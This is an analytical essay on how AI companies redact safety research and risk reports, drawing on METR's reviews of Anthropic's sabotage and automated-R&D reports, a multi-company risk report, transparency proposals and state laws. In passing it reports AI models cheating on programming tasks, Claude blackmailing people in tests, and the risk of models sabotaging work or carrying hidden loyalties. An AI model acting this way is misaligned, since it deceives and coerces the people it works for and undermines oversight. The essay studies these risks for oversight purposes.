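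The Forum's independence is another concern. In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement to share information through the Forum about threats, weaknesses and advances in capability, but they did not publish the full text. A commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* asked how many people worked for the Forum, whom they answered to and what its workshops had achieved. The author agreed that the post had recommended supporting the Forum without enough independent evidence.

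### Safety, competition and embarrassment

A company can have several reasons to remove the same passage. Suppose it finds a reliable way to stop its models from cheating on programming tasks. Publishing the method would make other companies' models safer and more useful, and the company would lose an advantage with customers. It might also want to keep the method secret until new regulations force its competitors to find one. If the method is too expensive to use, publishing it would invite questions about why the company doesn't use it. In each case, the company could truthfully say that the method has capability implications.

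Google DeepMind reportedly considers its commercial interests when deciding what research to publish. *On closed-door AI safety research* summarises an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former staff said it had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals. A company can use a discovery in its own products during an embargo, so such an embargo protects its lead more reliably than it slows AI progress.

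Accounts from OpenAI are mixed. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said the company published most of its research relevant to existential risk, though he thought he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said getting papers approved had become harder over the years, especially if they described a problem without offering a solution. Another former employee said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications. He said most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, and few were about its accuracy.

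Transformer also quotes a former OpenAI researcher who said there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If that is right, published research gives too favourable a picture even when every paper is accurate. Review can also affect which work people start, because researchers may not spend months on a project they don't expect to be able to publish.

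This evidence is mostly recollections, some anonymous, and *On closed-door AI safety research* says that lack of time probably explains most unpublished safety work. Still, companies do have some reason to fear publicity. A commenter on the post noted that newspapers had attacked Anthropic after it reported that Claude would blackmail people in tests. A company that found the same behaviour and said nothing would have avoided the criticism.

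Readers can't tell from a blank space why someone removed the text, though they can learn a little from the pattern of redactions. If a company publishes impressive scores that reveal a new direction for research but removes disappointing ones on safety grounds, its explanation is hard to believe. An outside reviewer who sees both the original and the redacted version can check much more.

### Should papers include a dual-use assessment?

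Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, propose that technical alignment papers should normally include a short assessment of dual-use risks, covering whether the new technique makes it easier for irresponsible or malicious people to misuse AI in dangerous ways. They argue that many current alignment techniques probably do, because an AI system is hard to misuse unless it reliably does what someone wants. They cite Anthropic's 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, a method in which one model helps train another according to written principles. The paper acknowledged that the method also made it easier to train harmful systems.

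The assessment would have to consider who could use the technique. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that anyone who can talk to a model can try to bypass its safeguards. RLHF requires the ability to train the model further, and techniques that change a model's internal signals require access to those signals. A paper on such a technique may therefore be fairly safe while only a few companies can apply it to powerful models, but become more dangerous when someone releases a powerful model's weights. Publishing weights along with a paper can undo much of the protection gained by redacting the method.

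Their proposal concerns misuse, so assessing capability uplift would require further questions. The code-checking team could state whether its method made the model better at writing programs, which parts of the paper a rival would find most useful, and how soon someone else would probably have discovered them. It could also say which details it removed and what readers can no longer check as a result.

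Such a section would take little effort to write, and it would make researchers think about these questions before they publish. But they would be judging their own work, with an incentive to call the risk small, and a frank answer could show rivals which part of the paper is most valuable. The team could avoid the second problem by giving the full assessment to a reviewer and publishing only a summary. The assessment would also be more useful if the team wrote it when the project begins, because they may describe the method in talks, grant applications and conversations with colleagues at other companies before the paper is finished.

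## How redaction has worked in published AI risk reports

Readers of a redacted document usually can't tell how much the missing text matters. Since 2025, though, the non-profit METR has repeatedly seen private versions of an AI company's risk reports, or the evidence behind them, and published its opinion of what the company withheld from the public. These are some of the best-documented cases of redaction in AI, because people outside the company saw both the public and the private material.

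AI risk reports are only indirect evidence about alignment research. A risk report argues that a company's models are safe enough to use, rather than presenting a new method. Companies also redact these reports to protect their security and trade secrets, not only to avoid helping others build stronger AI. But the reports contain details that bear on capabilities, such as how much more computing power a company used for its latest model, and people who want to check the company's safety argument may need those details.

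### Anthropic's pilot report

In summer 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on sabotage risk, meaning the risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It covered Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. On 20 August Anthropic gave a small team at METR the full text, along with the cuts it planned to make, and asked for public comments on both. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. It judged the cuts on four criteria:

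- Scope: what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
- Balance: whether the cuts were a reasonable compromise between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether any of the removed text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

The redactions were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filtered its training data, how it trained its models, how one generation differed from the next, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic said it made them to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR accepted both reasons and thought competitors could plausibly have benefited from the details. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers had some assurance that nothing was missing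 elsewhere.

Two pieces of removed information did matter to METR's assessment, and a rival would have wanted them too. One was an estimate of how much "effective compute" had grown for Opus 4. Effective compute is the amount of computing that a fixed set of algorithms would have needed to reach the same performance, so it counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. The other was what had changed between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic's argument relied partly on the limits of Opus 4's abilities, and Anthropic claimed that its conclusion also held for Opus 4.1, so METR needed both pieces to check the argument.

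METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this material for the public. The final report stated that Anthropic had shared the estimate and some details of the differences with METR, but did not disclose them. METR thought that was appropriate. Readers knew what kind of evidence existed and who had seen it, but they had to trust METR, which in turn had to trust Anthropic because it couldn't directly verify the estimate.

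METR tried to rely less on trust by asking Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about its models. It then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. It managed only one interview and found no substantial inconsistencies. Asking for more detail was more productive. Anthropic had first said that its training put negligible pressure on what the models wrote in their reasoning. After METR's request, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Even an unredacted copy of the original report would not have revealed that mistake, because Anthropic hadn't yet noticed it.

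### Five missing passages

On 11 February 2026 Anthropic sent METR a report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) used the same four criteria:

- On scope, it counted five cuts, each with a footnote.
- On justification, Anthropic had labelled four of the cuts as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR broadly agreed. It pointed out that one of the four contained no intellectual property, only commercially sensitive information, and that the public-safety label should also have mentioned operational security.
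- On balance, METR thought that releasing any of the five passages would have cost Anthropic something without telling the public much more about the risk. It did think that Anthropic could have released part of one passage at little cost.
- On materiality, the missing text did not have a large influence on METR's conclusions.

METR reached the same verdict on the cuts when it reviewed a revised version of the report dated 3 March.

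This verdict covers only text that Anthropic removed from the report. METR also asked more than two dozen questions, and it did not judge whether the report should have included the answers. Some of the answers were important. For example, Anthropic told METR privately that one published experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's abilities. METR also withdrew or softened several criticisms after private explanations, some of which readers never saw. A company that writes little will have little to redact, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness.

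Another of Anthropic's private answers concerned capabilities, and described changes in scale and training between Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because it closely resembled Opus 4.5 in training and ability. METR thought the models differed too much for that argument to offer strong assurance, partly because of those changes. Anthropic checked METR's review before publication, and METR reworded this point to reveal less about the changes. Both safety researchers and competitors had reasons to want the details. Publishing METR's judgement gave safety researchers some of the benefit while giving competitors very little.

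Anthropic also had the right to veto the whole review. But it let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if the review had never been published. METR said it wanted future agreements to let companies redact sensitive information but not block publication.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of METR's criticisms, and METR published reviews of both versions. In the second review, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) recommended that people read the review of the original. If METR had published only the second review, readers would have known less about how much outside criticism had improved the report.

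### Missing evidence without redactions

The next case involved no marked redactions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any cuts. But the argument relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

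The main evidence was a survey that asked 16 Anthropic employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so. Five had at first given other answers, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that 15 people thought the chance was below 50% and one hadn't said.

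METR also obtained the survey questions and found that "below 50%" was the lowest answer available. Respondents who put the chance at 45% or at 1% would have chosen the same answer, so even a unanimous result would have been little evidence of whether the risk was very low. METR (2026) concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate, but still accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of METR's own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field.

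Marking redactions would not have revealed the miscounted answer, because Anthropic hadn't removed anything from the sentence that contained it. An outsider had to see the material behind the report to find the error. The missing material, the wording of a staff survey, would have been harmless to publish because it could hardly help a rival train a model. METR described the questions in its review, and Anthropic again had a veto but made no redactions.

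### Four companies and a silent exit

Later that May METR published *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a broader assessment covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the report, each company gave METR access to the most capable models it was using internally and answered questions about non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public information it could use, METR wrote the public report. It sent them a draft as notice a week before publication, but didn't need their permission to publish.

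Giving up the veto was a real concession by the companies, but they kept two other ways to limit what readers learned. They could ask METR to remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. They could also leave at any time before approving the use of their information, and METR would not disclose that they had taken part. The report names four participants, but readers can't tell whether another company took part and withdrew because it expected an embarrassing result.

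METR put a redaction summary statement at the top of the report to help readers judge the effect of the cuts. There, METR stated that no missing information was important to the conclusions, except where the text explicitly noted it. If METR had considered important evidence missing, it would have had to qualify the statement. This lets readers know about important gaps without learning what was removed, but they depend on METR's idea of what is important. METR acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement, and that it had removed a number of interesting supporting details without mentioning them individually.

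METR also left out some things that no company had asked it to remove. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting their redactions. METR said that it needs good working relationships with companies to do its work, but that it stood by its conclusions. A commenter on METR's summary thought this showed the limits of voluntary evaluation, since the evaluator needs the company more than the reverse.

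### The evidence Anthropic removed in November

In the reports up to May, redactions hadn't greatly affected METR's main conclusions. That changed with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and to interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that number very uncertain too.

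METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is the clearest example in these reports of a company redacting to prevent capability uplift. METR's agreement allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some of the missing evidence hard even to describe without revealing it.

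The published report still contained information about models that Anthropic hadn't released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR called three of them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and said that their training had finished in July, August–September and September–October. An older one was called Unreleased 2022. These codenames weren't the ones Anthropic used internally. METR also reported that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

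Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times in its own report on a model called Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic could disclose those models' effect on the trend without explaining how it had built them. This is a fairly successful use of redaction, because outsiders who want to know how fast AI is advancing need the trend more than they need the methods. However, rivals also learn from it that faster progress is possible.

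The cuts did more damage to METR's account of what might happen next. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still say it had seen no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in that conclusion, and METR's understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the assessment, according to Infobae. Outside experts can't tell what changed METR's mind, or whether they would have drawn a different conclusion from the same data.

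A conclusion drawn from redacted evidence is harder to accept when interpreting that evidence takes judgement. Much of the evidence redacted from the report had several plausible interpretations, and METR says that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Outside criticism is especially valuable in such cases, and redaction prevented it. METR acknowledged that the report was not transparent about its evidence and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

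Selective redaction can also leave the weakest evidence most visible. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and partly because one person's productivity isn't the same as a company's pace. Readers could see this figure but not most of the evidence that METR trusted more.

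Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that revealing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. The argument favours Anthropic commercially, but it is plausible for this kind of evidence, since a list of what made one company's research faster could help another do the same.

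### When "less than two" means 1.97

On the same day, METR published a second document, for which it had compared the public and private versions of an earlier Anthropic report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report. METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

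Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the wording of the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private one, it put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

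Anthropic's public wording was not false, and the private version also said the central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But someone who read only the public version could have imagined a speed-up of 1.3x or 1.5x, with no sign that 2x was plausible. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

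This omission seems to have protected no one. A rival can't build a better model by learning that a number is 1.97 rather than only that it is below two, but a regulator deciding whether a company has reached a threshold of two would care a great deal about the exact figure. The details of how Anthropic achieved the speed-up would have been far more useful to a rival.

### Months in a small circle

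Redaction also affects the people who are allowed to see everything. Ajeya Cotra, who led METR's work on the four-company report, writes in her July 2026 essay *Total research transparency would be nice* that METR had to justify in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish was closely connected to the risk of misalignment. METR therefore had to plan its argument before it had seen the evidence and write questions whose relevance was immediately obvious.

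This worked for dangers METR already had in mind. It could ask whether any company's models reasoned in a form people can't read, rather than in English, and all four companies said no. It couldn't ask open questions such as "describe your training process in detail", which might have revealed a problem nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff checked the companies' answers before METR received them.

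For months only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all the information, because the companies still had the right to remove any of it from the report. Cotra recalls that many new considerations and ways of looking at the problem came up once the group could talk to more people. By then METR had already chosen its questions and gathered its evidence. She thinks few people in such a young field understand the subject well enough to work without outside criticism.

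Confidentiality also restricts what METR's staff can say, not just what appears in the final document. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff to use only public information when commenting on AI companies. It warns that even confirming that METR doesn't have access to something can reveal a secret by elimination. These precautions make companies more willing to share information, but they can also prevent people who know about a problem from correcting public misunderstandings of it.

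METR had much better access by the autumn. It could study Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interview the company's researchers. Yet it could publish a smaller share of its important evidence than in 2025, when Anthropic made only small cuts to the pilot report. The subjects differed, and a report on why AI research is speeding up was always likely to contain more secrets about capabilities. But a company may also be more willing to show outsiders sensitive material if it can later stop them from publishing it. If so, forbidding redactions could leave METR with less to see, and readers wouldn't necessarily learn more.

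### Plan A and total research transparency

The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about the future of AI, has proposed ending most of this secrecy. Its *Plan A*, also from July 2026, imagines an agreement between the United States and China to regulate advanced AI together. Each country could see all of the other's AI research and object to anything that seemed dangerous, and the two might agree to ban it. Cotra explains that this "total research transparency" would, roughly speaking, let anyone see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and run any experiment that a researcher can run.

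Nobody, including the developers' own researchers, would be able to directly see or copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Customers' data and a small amount of other sensitive information would also stay private.

Cotra gives several reasons to want this. Outside scientists wouldn't have to guess in advance which facts will matter, and they could discuss the facts with anyone from the first day. Rules would be much easier to enforce, because people could check whether a company was following them. Researchers at competing companies could join in, and they have the expertise to spot bad practices and a reason to point them out. It would also be harder for a company to train an AI system to be secretly loyal to it, which matters if governments and armies come to depend on AI systems.

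Under total transparency, companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Developers would also have to share every capability discovery with every other developer. This is less alarming in *Plan A*, because the same agreement would limit what developers could do with what they learned. Without the agreement, or if a country secretly broke it, transparency would spread the knowledge that people worried about capability uplift want to contain. Because the case for total transparency depends so heavily on an enforceable treaty, it is little help in deciding what a single company should publish today.

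Review by trusted outsiders has much smaller drawbacks. A company can show METR its training data or its newest model without showing them to a competitor, and the review can start before governments reach any agreement. The four-company report and Anthropic's reviews show that this can work, at least when companies cooperate. Outside review also suits evidence about capabilities, because a few people can check whether a safety argument depends on a secret without learning enough to build a product from it, or without wanting to build one if they do.

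The weakness is that everyone else has to trust the reviewers' competence and independence. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, according to KSL. Companies give it free use of their models, though, and it uses some of that access for its own research. A second group with the same access could check whether METR had interpreted ambiguous evidence sensibly, and would make it harder for a company to cut off an evaluator that criticised it. It would also increase the number of people who might leak the evidence.

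Cotra expects the world will probably have to settle for some form of third-party auditing. She thinks it could achieve a great deal, especially if evaluators work inside companies for longer and don't have to rely on prepared answers. But she thinks anything less than total transparency will make it harder to know whether people can trust very powerful AI systems.

### Legal rules on redaction

California and New York both let AI companies redact safety documents but require them to explain the redactions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new advanced model. A developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must say what kind of information it removed and why,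 as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

SB 53 doesn't require the developer to show the full text to an independent reviewer, so a reader could find a justification for redactions that sounds honest but have no way to check it unless the state investigated. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. This matters for redaction because a document can mislead people through what it leaves out, even if every sentence in it is true.

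New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and its redaction rule is much the same, including the duties to explain redactions and keep the removed information. Neither state treats capability uplift as a separate reason for secrecy. A company that wanted to keep a training method from its rivals would normally call it a trade secret.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides for regulators to receive more information than the public. The code is voluntary, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports, normally without redactions, and keep the supporting records for at least ten years. They publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and may leave out anything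 that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike California law, the code doesn't require companies to explain each cut to the public, but the regulator normally receives the full document without having to open an investigation.

These rules apply to documents that developers produce themselves. METR wrote the November report on research at Anthropic, and Anthropic could redact it under an agreement between the two organisations, so California's duty to explain redactions didn't obviously apply. What readers learned about the missing evidence depended on the disclosure rights METR had negotiated.

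Under its own Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and can remove sensitive information from them. In some circumstances it also brings in outside reviewers who see the full text or something close to it. The policy lets Anthropic decide what is too sensitive for the public, so how it applies the policy matters at least as much as the wording. In his statement, McCandlish called the November cuts a trade-off that he thought Anthropic had got right, and said the company was still assessing the pros and cons. ETV Bharat quotes him as promising another report within weeks, with Anthropic's analysis of how fast its AI was progressing and what that meant for the company under the policy.
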